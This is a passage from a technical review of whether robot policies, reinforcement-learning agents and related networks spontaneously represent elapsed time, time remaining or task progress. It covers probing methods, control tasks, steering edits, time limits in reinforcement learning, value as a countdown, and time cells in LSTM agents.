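# Spontaneous representations of task progress and time in sequential decision models

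## What it means for a policy to represent time or progress

A sequential decision model is a neural network that acts, or predicts the results of acting, step by step. Examples include robot controllers, game-playing agents, and language models that use software tools to work through long tasks. Researchers have found signals in some of these networks that track how long a run has lasted, how long it has left, or how much of the task is complete, although nobody trained the networks to produce them. These findings are easy to overstate because the three quantities change together in ordinary data.

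In a simulated robot task, time can pass without progress. The instruction tells the robot to pick up a cube and place it on a target three times, then press a button. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) recorded a robot controller whose median button press on this task came at step 579, about 29 seconds in. Suppose the robot puts the cube down for the second time at step 400, stands still for 100 steps, or five seconds, and then continues at its usual pace, so that it presses the button at step 679. During the pause, the elapsed time increases but the number of completed placements stays at two.

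*Elapsed time* is the number of steps since the episode began, and *time remaining* is the number until it ends. The *count* of completed events is here the number of times the cube has reached the target. *Task progress* is how much of the task is done, and it needs a convention. *ProgressCompass* (2026), a paper on progress estimates for robots, takes a task of K ordered steps and sets

p = (steps completed + fraction of the current step completed) / K.

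Three repetitions and a button press make K = 4, so after two repetitions p = 0.5.

| Quantity | Pause begins | Pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 400 steps | 500 steps |
| Time remaining | 279 steps | 179 steps |
| Completed repetitions | 2 | 2 |
| Task progress | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zhang and An call such an interval a *null event*: it takes time and changes nothing the task depends on.

Progress can also change while the count stays the same. While the robot carries the cube for the third time, the count stays at 2 and p climbs towards 0.75. If the cube slips, p drops but the count is still 2. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces progress labels that account for such setbacks. Its dataset of 3,156 real-robot episodes marks the frames in which the robot grasped at nothing or dropped an object. The progress label falls during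 each marked interval, at most as fast as it had been rising, while elapsed time keeps increasing.

Most training data contain few such moments. In the demonstrations for the cube task, elapsed time alone gives the right number of completed repetitions 89% of the time, against 47% for always guessing the commonest number. A network that imitates these demonstrations can do well by following either a clock or a count, and only an unusual episode will show which. (With pauses, Zhang and An's controller pressed the button too early.)

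### The models and what they can remember

A *policy*, such as the robot controller above, maps what an agent has observed to its next action. A *world model* predicts how an environment will change, often given the agent's actions. Both compute long lists of numbers between input and output, called *hidden states* or *activations*, and any internal signal about time must be in these numbers.

A policy that receives only the present observation is memoryless. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) that when a task repeats a pick, the first and second look almost the same on camera, so a memoryless model will tend to give them the same progress value. Such a model can still follow progress that is visible in the scene, for instance when objects pile up in a basket. A recurrent network passes its hidden state from each step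 to the next, so it can keep a count or track elapsed time. Other designs store past observations. Zhang and An's policy keeps 32 camera frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far, each labeled with its time step.

That policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It builds on π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers usually make a VLA by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations. The main component is a *transformer*, which splits its input into pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each. Each layer adds its result to that list rather than replacing it (zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ(zᵢ)), so information that enters early can persist through the later layers even if those layers don't use it.

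### When a signal counts as spontaneous

A time or progress signal is *spontaneous* if neither time nor progress was a training target. Wang and colleagues trained their estimator directly on their error-aware labels, so its signal is not spontaneous. A policy that learns by imitation is trained to predict the demonstrator's next action, so a time signal inside it would be spontaneous. How much we can learn from such a signal still depends on whether the task required timing and whether time was in the input.

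An agent rewarded only for acting after the right delay must have some way to track elapsed time. In imitation learning, the demonstrations, rather than a reward, create this need. In Zhang and An's StopCube task, for example, the demonstrating robot hovers motionless above a button for a median of 198 steps before pressing it, so a clock is part of the solution. Picking up a cube three times requires a count, and a clock in a policy for that task would be a by-product of the demonstrations' steady pace.

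Zhang and An trained two versions of their policy that differed only in whether the stored frames had time stamps. They recovered elapsed time almost perfectly from the stamped version's memory, with an R² of 0.999 (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average), but the stamps had supplied that information. They still recovered it from the version without stamps, with an R² of 0.92. The 32 stored frames always span the whole episode, so their order doesn't give absolute time. That leaves their content as the source, such as how much the scene changes from one stored frame to the next.

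The version without time stamps meets the strictest definition of "spontaneous" because its input has no time stamps, its task involves no timing, and its training uses no time labels. But the probe that estimated time received all 32 encoded frames at once, so it may have done some of the computation itself.

### Reading a quantity with a probe

A *probe* is a small model that takes another network's activations as input and predicts a chosen quantity. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) run π0.5 over recorded demonstrations, save one layer's activations at every step, average them over the tokens into a single vector z, and label each vector with the quantity to be predicted. Their linear probe predicts w·z + b, a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average absolute error and leaves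 the policy unchanged.

The probe is trained on four fifths of the episodes and scored on the rest. Each episode has to fall entirely in one set or the other, because neighbouring steps look nearly alike and a probe trained on step 300 of an episode will get step 301 right just because it resembles step 300.

R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average label. For a label that runs evenly from 1 to 0, an R² of 0.8 means a typical error of about 0.13. R² has no lower limit. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe on the raw observations instead of the activations, it scored −2,628 on unfamiliar episodes, while the probe on activations scored 0.81. They conclude that the policy's processing makes the quantity linearly readable. The comparison is weak evidence for this, though, because a score that low mostly shows that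 the raw-observation probe, trained on 50 episodes, failed on new data.

Their label, which they call task progress, is τ = 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the successful demonstration. It falls from 1 to 0, so it measures the fraction of the episode remaining. They acknowledge that this equates progress with time. In the cube example, the moment after the second repetition has τ = 0.31 if the robot works straight through. If a pause follows, the same moment has τ = 0.41, and τ falls to 0.26 during the pause.

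In real demonstrations, elapsed time can be a poor measure of progress. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that under time-based labels, a fully flattened T-shirt can receive any progress value from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. *SARM* instead divides each demonstration into named stages and gives each stage a share of the progress scale equal to its average share of the total duration. Elapsed time sets the progress values only within a stage.

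If all episodes had the same length, τ would be elapsed time on another scale, but when lengths vary, the same step can correspond to different values of τ. Zhang and An's median press times run from step 279 for one repetition to step 852 for five, so at step 200 τ could be 0.28 or 0.77. A step counter alone cannot produce both values, but a step counter combined with the number of repetitions given in the instruction very nearly can. If τ can be decoded accurately across mixed lengths, the network therefore has more information than a step count, but it may not represent how much of the task has been done.

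A high score may also reflect the probe more than the network, since a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in a vocabulary a random tag. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real tags was far less informative about the network. They call the gap between real and random accuracy *selectivity*, and the larger gap for linear probes is the main argument for using them. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling the τ labels across all steps, and found a large gap even for their bigger probes.

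A full shuffle is a weak control for a label that tracks time. It breaks the link between label and step number along with everything else, so a probe that uses only the step number easily beats it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label sequences between examples, which preserves whatever position alone predicts. On a bracket-matching task, its control probes scored 24%, exactly what position allows, and the real probes scored 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position. Its probes, which predict success from a language model's hidden states, still beat that control by 0.28 and 0.26 in two models, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The same control for τ would test whether a probe at step 200 separates short episodes from long ones.

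### Readable, responsive, used

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three claims people make when they say a network "represents" something. In their example, a robot has to pick up a red mug, and the quantity in question is the height of the target object.

*Weak decodability* means that a probe predicts the height on new episodes that resemble its training data. If the red mug was the target in every training episode, a probe that only locates the red mug will meet this standard.

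*Strong decodability* means that the reading also changes correctly, without retraining the probe, when the inputs that determine the quantity change. If the instruction changes to "pick up the blue bowl", the reading should switch to the height of that bowl. For time and progress, the natural change is a pause, which should raise a reading of elapsed time and leave a reading of completed repetitions unchanged. Repetitions were only weakly decodable in Zhang and An's stamped policy. A probe for them had an R² of 0.96 on ordinary held-out episodes, but its reading rose by 1.38 repetitions when two pauses entered the memory.

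*Steerability* means that editing the internal signal changes behaviour as a real change in the quantity would. To move a reading from ζ to ζ′, the experimenter replaces z with

z + (ζ′ − ζ) · w / ‖w‖²,

which shifts the probe's output by exactly the intended amount. If the edit raises the mug's apparent height by ten centimetres, the arm should reach ten centimetres higher. The test compares the edited policy's actions with its actions on a real input of that kind. In π0.5, Bhardwaj and colleagues could read progress and could not steer with it.

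What a probe can decode often differs from what affects the model's behaviour. A probe finds any direction in the activations that correlates with its label, including what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects, then copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the total from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly, yet copying a single object's token changed an answer of 1 to 2, or 2 to 1. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one where the object tokens did not affect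 the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a related result from amnesic probing, which deletes the information a probe has found and measures the effect on behaviour. The size of that effect need not match the probe's accuracy.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, found the same gap in Octo-Small, a robot policy that receives the current and previous camera frames. Probes could decode the previous frame's content from every layer after the first, with an R² of up to 0.40, but at most 0.02 remained once they subtracted what the current frame already predicted. The stored past made a significant extra difference to the robot's movements only when they blacked out the current frame. They acknowledge that probing for a frame's content could miss a more abstract record of the past, such as task progress.

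A failed edit also does not prove that a signal is unused. Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed along only one direction, at one layer, with one strength, and the policy's actions may depend on the same quantity in a form that this push does not change.

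## Why training could produce a time or progress variable

Training changes a network to improve its score on an objective. In reinforcement learning the objective is reward, and many such agents also learn to predict how much reward is still to come. In imitation learning the objective is to match a demonstrator's actions. A network may learn to track time under any of these objectives if doing so improves its score, but in many tasks it does not.

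### Time limits

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a reward of 1 three steps to its left and a reward of 10 eight steps to its right. The episode ends when the agent collects either reward or runs out of steps. With ten steps left, it should go right, but with five left it cannot reach the larger reward and should go left. The corridor looks the same in both cases, so a policy that sees only the corridor must choose the wrong direction in one of them.

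Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that under a time limit, the time remaining is part of the environment's state. They describe the environment as a stack of copies, one per time step, and every action moves the agent to the next copy. An agent without access to time cannot tell the copies apart.

In one of their tasks, a car sits in a queue nine slots from its exit. Waiting advances it one slot with 50% probability. Overtaking advances it one slot with 80% probability but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. With nine steps left, the car must advance at every step, so constant overtaking succeeds 13% of the time and constant waiting 0.2%. With unlimited time, constant waiting always succeeds, while constant overtaking succeeds only about 35% of the time. An agent given the remaining time as an input learned to adjust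 its risk-taking to the time left. Agents without that input settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

The benefit of a clock can be small, though. If the agent in the corridor is equally likely to have five or ten steps left, always going right earns 5 on average and choosing correctly earns 5.5. A clock helps only when the agent can meet the same situation with different amounts of time left, so if every episode starts at that spot with ten steps left, always going right is optimal and a clock adds nothing.

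Pardo and colleagues supplied the time remaining, so their experiments show that it is useful but not that a network will construct it. They note that if the time limit never varies, elapsed time is enough, and the agent could measure that itself. Measuring it requires memory. If the limit varies and the input doesn't reveal it, the agent can't determine the time remaining even if it counts steps perfectly.

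An agent also needs a clock mainly near the end of a task. In the corridor, the best action is the same whenever eight or more steps remain. An appendix to *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in environments whose rules do not change, where the optimal policy does not depend on time until the end approaches. If the task has no end, the optimal policy never depends on time. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that it may do so when developers cut an endless task into finite episodes.

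The training algorithm determines whether the cutoff matters. Developers often stop episodes early just to give the agent more varied experience. If the algorithm treats the cutoff as a real end, the agent learns to maximise reward before it. Pardo and colleagues' simulated one-legged robot, which received the time remaining as an input, learned to throw itself forward just before its 300 steps ran out. If the algorithm instead adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cutoff, this incentive disappears. A robot trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

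A less common reason for time-dependent behaviour is how an agent discounts delayed rewards. Standard training multiplies a reward's value by a constant factor for each step of delay, so the comparison between a reward now and a larger one a step later is the same at every step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, consider hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at step t is worth 1/(1 + t) of its size as judged from the start. An agent choosing between $1 at step t and $1.10 at step t + 1 should then take the dollar at step 0 but wait at step 365. The two offers are worth the same at step 9, so the agent has to know whether it is before or after that step.

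### Value as a countdown

Time can matter for predicting reward even when it hardly matters for choosing actions. At step 900 of a 1,000-step episode, an agent balancing a pole has much the same job as at step 100, but far less reward left to collect. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with and without a time input. The agent with the input learned that the expected reward declines towards the end of the episode, while the agent without it learned a single average.

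An agent's *value* estimate is its prediction of discounted future reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the constant by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. If a reward of 1 is certain to arrive in n steps and nothing else will, then

V = γⁿ, so n = ln V / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away gives V ≈ 0.37, and one 10 steps away gives V ≈ 0.90. The value rises as the reward approaches, and anyone who knows γ can convert it into a number of steps. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) uses this conversion to plan routes through simulated mazes. Under another common scheme, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Without discounting, the value at n steps from the goal is then −n, as *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) points out. In both cases, accurate reward predictions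 encode the number of steps left to the goal, although nobody gave the agent time labels.

The conversion fails once the reward is uncertain or its size varies. If a reward of size R arrives in n steps with probability p, and otherwise nothing does, then V = pRγⁿ. One number cannot determine three unknowns. A 50% chance of a reward of 1 in 31 steps has the same value at γ = 0.99 as a certain reward of 1 in 100 steps, and so does a certain reward of 10 in 329 steps:

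| Prospect | V at γ = 0.99 | V at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 in 100 steps, certain | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| Reward of 1 in 31 steps, 50% chance | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Reward of 10 in 329 steps, certain | 0.37 | below 0.000001 |

A rising value signal may therefore mean that the reward is getting nearer, or that it has become larger or more likely. Other ways of computing value have the same problem. *Learning with Value-Ramp* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2016) proposes an algorithm in which value falls by a fixed amount for each step of distance from the reward. If that amount is 1, a reward of 10 eight steps away and a reward of 5 three steps away both have a value of 2.

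The last column of the table suggests a way to separate n from p and R. Dividing the values at two discount factors cancels p and R and leaves (γ₁/γ₂)ⁿ, from which n can be calculated. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a simulated track of 15 positions, varying the size and timing of the reward. A decoder given values at three discount factors could recover the timing independently of the size, even before learning was complete, when a single value may be low only because the agent has had little practice. Standard agents learn with one discount factor, so their value estimates do not separate timing from size in this way.

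Value also differs from elapsed time during a pause. In the cube task, the robot that stops at step 400 has 179 steps of work left. If a reward of 1 followed the button press, the value for an agent that always expected to resume work at once would stay at about 0.17 throughout the five-second pause, while elapsed time rose by 100 steps. Its value would track the work remaining, which is closer to task progress than to time.

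Even when the reward is certain and its size is known, the countdown is imprecise at long range. At 400 steps and γ = 0.99, the value is only 0.018, and an error of 0.01 can move the implied distance to anywhere from 356 to 481 steps. At 100 steps, the same error moves it by about three. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether the distances implied by their agents' values were consistent, meaning that the direct distance between two places never exceeded the distance via a third. Violations averaged at most 3.1 steps among nearby places, but more than 570 over all distances.

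### Imitating a steady pace

A policy trained only by imitation receives no reward, so neither of the arguments above applies to it directly. Its training penalises errors in predicting the demonstrator's next action, so any feature that reduces those errors is useful. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) states that, for the best possible predictor, adding a feature reduces the expected cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, by exactly the information the feature gives about the answer beyond what the other inputs already give.

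In the cube task with three repetitions, the scene looks the same each time the robot puts the cube down. After each of the first two placements, the demonstrator picks the cube up again, and after the third it presses the button. A policy that sees only the scene has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about which comes next. If every demonstration runs at the same pace, elapsed time removes all of that uncertainty, and a count of placements adds nothing. The count is a better predictor only if the pace varies enough that elapsed time sometimes predicts the wrong action.

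A steady pace matters for individual waits as well. *Informational and Causal Architecture of Continuous-time Renewal and Hidden Semi-Markov Processes* (2016) analyses events separated by independent random waits. In general, the best predictor of the next event must track the time since the last one, unless the wait is equally likely to end at any moment regardless of how long it has lasted. An imitator therefore has a reason to track how long the hover before the press in StopCube has lasted, but would not if the demonstrator pressed with the same small probability at every step. A network could track the time since the hover began without tracking the time since the episode began.

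A feature that helps predict a demonstrator's actions may still lead a policy to act badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving policy whose input includes the brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians. The paper also reproduces results from a driving simulator in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one without, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Elapsed time could mislead a policy in the same way, since it correlates with the demonstrator's progress without causing it.

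Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *BPP* that a reliable count is hard to learn from expert demonstrations. Their simulated robot enters a seven-digit password, so it must track how many buttons it has pressed. A classifier could read this number from the policy's features on expert demonstrations but did much worse on the policy's own attempts. Training the policy to predict the number explicitly improved accuracy on new demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They attribute the failure to demonstrations that cover too few of the histories a robot produces when it makes mistakes. A progress variable learned from smooth demonstrations may therefore be accurate only for smooth episodes, whether it emerges on its own or is trained explicitly.

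### When no clock is expected

A clock cannot improve an agent's behaviour if the current observation is enough to choose the best action and there is no time limit. A robot clearing a table can pick up whatever is still there, however long ago it started. An imitator doesn't need a clock either if the demonstrator's choices depend only on what is in view. Pardo and colleagues give further reasons why agents without a time input often do well under time limits. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, or the observations may contain cues that correlate with time, such as the distance covered.

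A network may still contain a time signal that it does not need, because cues of this kind, such as the number of objects left on the table, pass through its activations. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, formalise how an environment can store the past in this way. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that another observation came before it, such as a folded page corner that shows where a reader stopped. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be dropped without losing information about what comes next. In their experiments, an agent that could see the shortest path to a goal earned more reward than an agent that could not see the path but had four times as many weights. This is weaker evidence about memory than the theorem, since a visible path also shows the agent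 where to go.

A memoryless policy can use such traces to follow progress, but it cannot store elapsed time, because identical observations produce identical activations. If the robot stands still in an unchanging scene, its activations will be the same in the fifth second as in the first. The policy can track elapsed time only if something in view changes steadily, such as a clock on the wall or a glass filling with water. In principle, a memoryless robot could also keep time with its own body, by lowering its arm slightly at each step and pressing the button when the arm reached a certain height, but it would not learn to do this by imitating a demonstrator that hovers motionless.

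## Reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch

An agent rewarded for good timing can learn to use its own body to keep time, which an imitator would not learn to do. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on a task borrowed from experiments with people and monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by shifting its gaze slightly at each step. A red cue flashes, and a yellow cue follows 10 to 100 frames later (0.17 to 1.67 seconds). The agent must then let the same interval pass before it moves its gaze onto a green target. It earns a reward if the two intervals match closely enough.

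Nothing on the screen shows how much time has passed, and the agent receives no time labels, so a successful agent must track elapsed time in some way. Deverett and colleagues compared two designs. One passes the images through a 128-unit LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. The other has no memory and sees only the current frame.

### Clocks kept in behaviour

The memoryless agent learned the task, although more slowly and less accurately than the LSTM agent. After the red cue, its gaze followed a fixed path across the screen. The view differed slightly at each point on the path, so it was enough to determine how long ago the cue had appeared. When the yellow cue flashed, the gaze left this path and took another fixed route to the target. A longer first interval made the whole journey longer. The LSTM agent's gaze stayed near the centre of the screen throughout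 the first interval.

The memoryless agent's own movements store information outside its network, and that information guides its later actions. Deverett and colleagues call this method *autostigmergy*. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes the general principle that an agent can change what it will perceive so that a memoryless policy performs well. The agent needs no special incentive to do this. Martin and colleagues found that agents could benefit from a visible trail they left simply by moving around.

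Success on a timing task is therefore weak evidence of an internal clock. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), which presents memory tests for simulated robots, notes that an agent can solve memory tasks without a memory module by encoding intervals in learned action sequences. A successful probe would not prove that an agent has an internal clock either. The hidden units of Deverett and colleagues' memoryless agent varied with the interval, so a probe could probably decode time from them, but the decoded time would stop changing if an experimenter held the agent's gaze still.

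A clock of this kind also needs enough distinct views. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated kitchen with at most 15 squares. In one task, the agent puts an onion in an oven, which cooks for a short or a long time and then signals that the soup is ready. The agent has to take the soup to one counter after a short cooking time and to another after a long one. Among the training runs in which the agent learned to deliver soup, an LSTM agent with 125 units learned to tell the durations apart in every run, and a memoryless agent did so in 8.3%.

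Pednekar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning without a memory cannot provide reliable timing on this task. The layout of the kitchen may explain much of the difference from the gaze task. A memoryless agent could use its position to record how long the oven has been running, but it has to stand next to the oven to collect the soup, and going there erases most of the record. The gaze task doesn't require the agent to return to a particular place before it responds.

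### Counters and oscillators

The LSTM agent in the gaze task reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including intervals not used in training. Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of its 128 units by the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation. This signal rises from the red cue to the yellow cue, then falls back to its starting level in about the same amount of time. Because the signal restarts with each trial and an episode can contain 50 trials, it does not show how long the episode has lasted.

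*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism in a 256-unit LSTM agent that watches a video one frame at a time and has to mark every fourth frame. Most of its units oscillated with a period of four frames, and the units that most influenced the marking action oscillated most strongly. The first principal component, which explained 56% of the variation, had the same period. In agents that had to mark every second, third or fifth frame, the period changed to match.

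These oscillations could be a clock or the commands that the clock triggers, since any unit that drives an action every four frames has to vary with a four-frame period. In a variant of the task, the agent's actions earned no reward until a red frame appeared. The oscillations were weaker and had other periods before the red frame, and became strong with roughly the target period only after it, which fits either explanation. Pednekar and colleagues inferred the units' role from the size of their weights, without removing or editing the units.

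Changing the video gave better evidence for an internal clock. The trained agent earned the full 5 points per episode on a blank video, which gave no visual cue about when to act, and 4.35 on randomly ordered frames. But the agent needed a coherent video to develop this timing, since agents trained from the start on blank, constant or random videos never learned the task.

A difference between the two tasks may explain why one agent counted and the other oscillated. In the gaze task, the interval changed from trial to trial, so the agent had to measure it. In the video task, the interval was always the same, and the agent only needed to track its position in the cycle. A pure four-frame oscillation has the same value at frames 3, 7 and 11, so a probe could not use it to tell how many frames had passed in total.

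Small agents also struggle to time several intervals at once. In another of the *Chronocooked* tasks, several ovens start at different moments, and the agent has to classify the duration of each. The recurrent agents succeeded in 79% of tests with two ovens but only about 25% with three. More training might have helped, since no run with three ovens reached the performance target before the training budget ran out.

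### Time cells in tasks that need no clock

Some agents time their actions even when doing so doesn't increase their reward. In the simplest kitchen task, the soup is ready after a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 24, but the oven doesn't show when. There is no penalty for checking early, so an agent can do as well as possible by checking at every step until the soup comes out. The memoryless agents did roughly this. The recurrent agents with 125 or more units usually waited before checking, and they waited longer when the cooking time was longer, although their waits did not consistently match it. They also moved in many different ways while waiting. Pednekar and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the agents were keeping time internally rather than through a fixed routine of movements, but they did not examine the networks' activations.

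*Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lin, Huang and Richards, 2023) examines how such agents represent time. In animal brains, neuroscientists have found *time cells*, neurons that are each most active at a particular moment in an interval, and *ramping cells*, whose activity rises or falls steadily. It is hard to establish whether these cells help an animal behave correctly, but in an artificial agent an experimenter can remove any unit at any moment and measure the effect.

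Lin and colleagues trained 50 agents on each of two tasks. Every agent had an LSTM with 128 units, which fed both its policy and its value estimate.

- In the *duration-comparison task*, the agent sees two stimuli, each lasting between 10 and 40 steps, with a 20-step delay between them. It then has to choose the longer one.
- In the *memory task*, the agent sees a stimulus on the left or the right. After a 40-step delay, both stimuli appear, and it has to choose the one it did not see before.

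The first task requires the agent to track time, and the second does not. Once the agents were choosing correctly more than 90% of the time, Lin and colleagues froze the weights and recorded 5,000 episodes. They averaged each unit's activity at every step of the interval to get a curve λ(t). A unit counted as a ramping cell if this curve had a correlation of at least 0.9 with a straight line. To find time cells, they calculated

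I = Σₜ p(t) · λ(t) · log₂(λ(t) / λ̄),

where p(t) is the share of time spent at step t and λ̄ is the unit's average activity. A unit with constant activity scores zero. To count as a time cell, a unit had to score above the 99th percentile of scores from scrambled data. Both kinds of cell also had to behave consistently across trials, and a unit could count as both.

Both tasks produced time cells and ramping cells. The number of time cells was similar in the two tasks, but ramping cells were much more common in the duration-comparison task. Lin and colleagues then applied the same criteria to untrained networks and found that almost every unit counted as a time cell and none counted as a ramping cell.

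The scrambling procedure helps explain this result. It shifts the activity in each episode by a random number of steps before averaging, which flattens any regular pattern. A unit can therefore pass the comparison with scrambled data if its activity changes in the same way during each interval. Even with random weights, a recurrent network's activity keeps changing after an input and repeats those changes on the next trial. Time cells, by this definition, are therefore no evidence that training taught the agent to track time. Ramping cells are better evidence because they appeared only in trained networks, but they also appeared in the memory task, where the agent has no need to track time.

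Lin and colleagues suspected that the agents' value estimates were responsible, since discounted value rises as a reward approaches. To test this, they trained agents on the memory task with two separate recurrent networks, one for value and one for the policy. Many of these agents failed to learn. In those that succeeded, the value network had many time cells and ramping cells, while the policy network had oscillating units and almost no ramping cells. Units in the value network behaved almost identically after left and right stimuli, but most units in the policy network behaved differently, as the policy must remember the stimulus to choose correctly.

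The ramping cells in the value network may do little more than track the value estimate. Lin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the value of a guaranteed reward of 1 rises from 0.67 to 1 over a 40-step delay. This rise is nearly linear, so a unit that followed it would easily meet the criterion for a ramping cell.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks with 50 recurrent units to predict value only, without a policy. In the task, an odour signals that a reward will follow 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one of the two versions, no reward arrives on 10% of trials. The researchers calculated what an ideal observer would believe at each moment about the task's hidden state, including how long the task had been in its current phase. They then used a linear map to predict these beliefs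 from the network's activity. In the two versions, the map reached an R² of 0.61 and 0.67 after training, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 before. Learning to predict value therefore made the beliefs easier to decode, but the untrained networks already gave about three fifths of the final score.

### Removing the time cells

Lin and colleagues used two methods to find out whether the time and ramping cells helped the agents choose correctly.

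In a *lesion*, they set a unit's activity to zero at every step. Because each recurrent unit influences the others at the next step, a lesion also disturbs the remaining units. *Silencing* avoids this side effect. At each step, the intact network computed its activity as usual, and they copied this activity. They set the chosen units to zero in the copy and passed it to the layers that select the action. The original activity carried over to the next step.

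Suppose unit A keeps unit B active, and only B influences the choice of action. Lesioning A would harm the agent's performance because B would change too, but silencing A would not affect performance because B would still behave normally.

Lin and colleagues lesioned from 5 to 125 of the network's 128 units, in steps of five. For each agent, they repeated this with 50 random selections each of time cells, ramping cells and units from the whole network. In both tasks, lesioning time cells did no more harm than lesioning ramping cells or random units. Silencing units gave the same pattern, but it took many more units to reduce performance. They conclude that time and ramping cells contribute mostly by sustaining the activity of the whole network, and that the policy does not depend on a few units that act as a clock.

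This experiment is less decisive than it looks because time and ramping cells made up a much larger share of these networks than of animal brains, so a random selection of units would include many of them. The agents must also have used duration information to solve the duration-comparison task. If it makes no difference which units are missing, the most likely explanation is that this information is spread across most of the network. Amnesic probing would be a more direct test because it would delete the time information and leave the units in place.

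A simplified version of the memory task gives clearer evidence that an agent can have time cells without using them. In this version, the correct choice was always on the left, so the agent had nothing to remember. Time and ramping cells still formed, but lesions did much less damage than in the original task. The memory of the stimulus faded during the delay until a decoder could not identify the stimulus better than chance.

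### Errors and places

Lin and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read elapsed time on trials that the agent got right, and it was equally accurate on trials that the agent got wrong. If the agent's choices depended on its encoding of time, one might expect the decoder to be less accurate on the wrong trials. Huang, Lin and Richards (2022) had reported the same pattern in *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception*, using four agents with 512 units each. Their decoder identified the current step of a stimulus with 99.56% accuracy. Both papers conclude that encoding time is separate from judging duration.

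The design makes this conclusion hard to support. Lin and colleagues reset the network's hidden state after every trial and describe no noise in its activity, so two trials with the same pair of durations should produce the same activity. The agent then samples its action from the policy's probabilities. If it is right on one of these trials and wrong on the other, only the random draw differs. The decoder would be equally accurate on both, even if the policy relied entirely on the clock. An agent could also measure both durations correctly and make a mistake when comparing them.

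In the same recordings, most units peaked at the same step whether the stimulus lasted 10 steps or 40, so they were tracking elapsed time rather than the fraction of the stimulus that had passed. The agent could not have known that fraction before the stimulus ended. The decoder could also read elapsed time during the delay between the two stimuli, when the agent had no use for it.

The time signal became much harder to separate from other information once the agent could move. In a spatial version of the memory task, the agent sees a triangular arena from above and has to move to each stimulus. Some of its 256 LSTM units again looked like time cells and ramping cells. Lin and colleagues measured how much information the activity carried about time, location and stimulus together, then randomised each variable in turn to see how much information was lost. Randomising location caused a significant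 loss (p = 0.00001), but randomising time (p = 0.117) or stimulus (p = 0.144) did not.

A trained agent tends to take a similar route on every trial, so a unit that responds to a particular place will usually be active at about the same moment and look like a time cell. The result shows that an agent with a recurrent memory can have apparent time cells that mostly reflect its location, though it does not rule out a weak time signal that the test missed. Holding the agent in one place for a while would separate the two explanations, because the activity of a unit that responds to location would then stop changing.

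### Learned and built-in clocks

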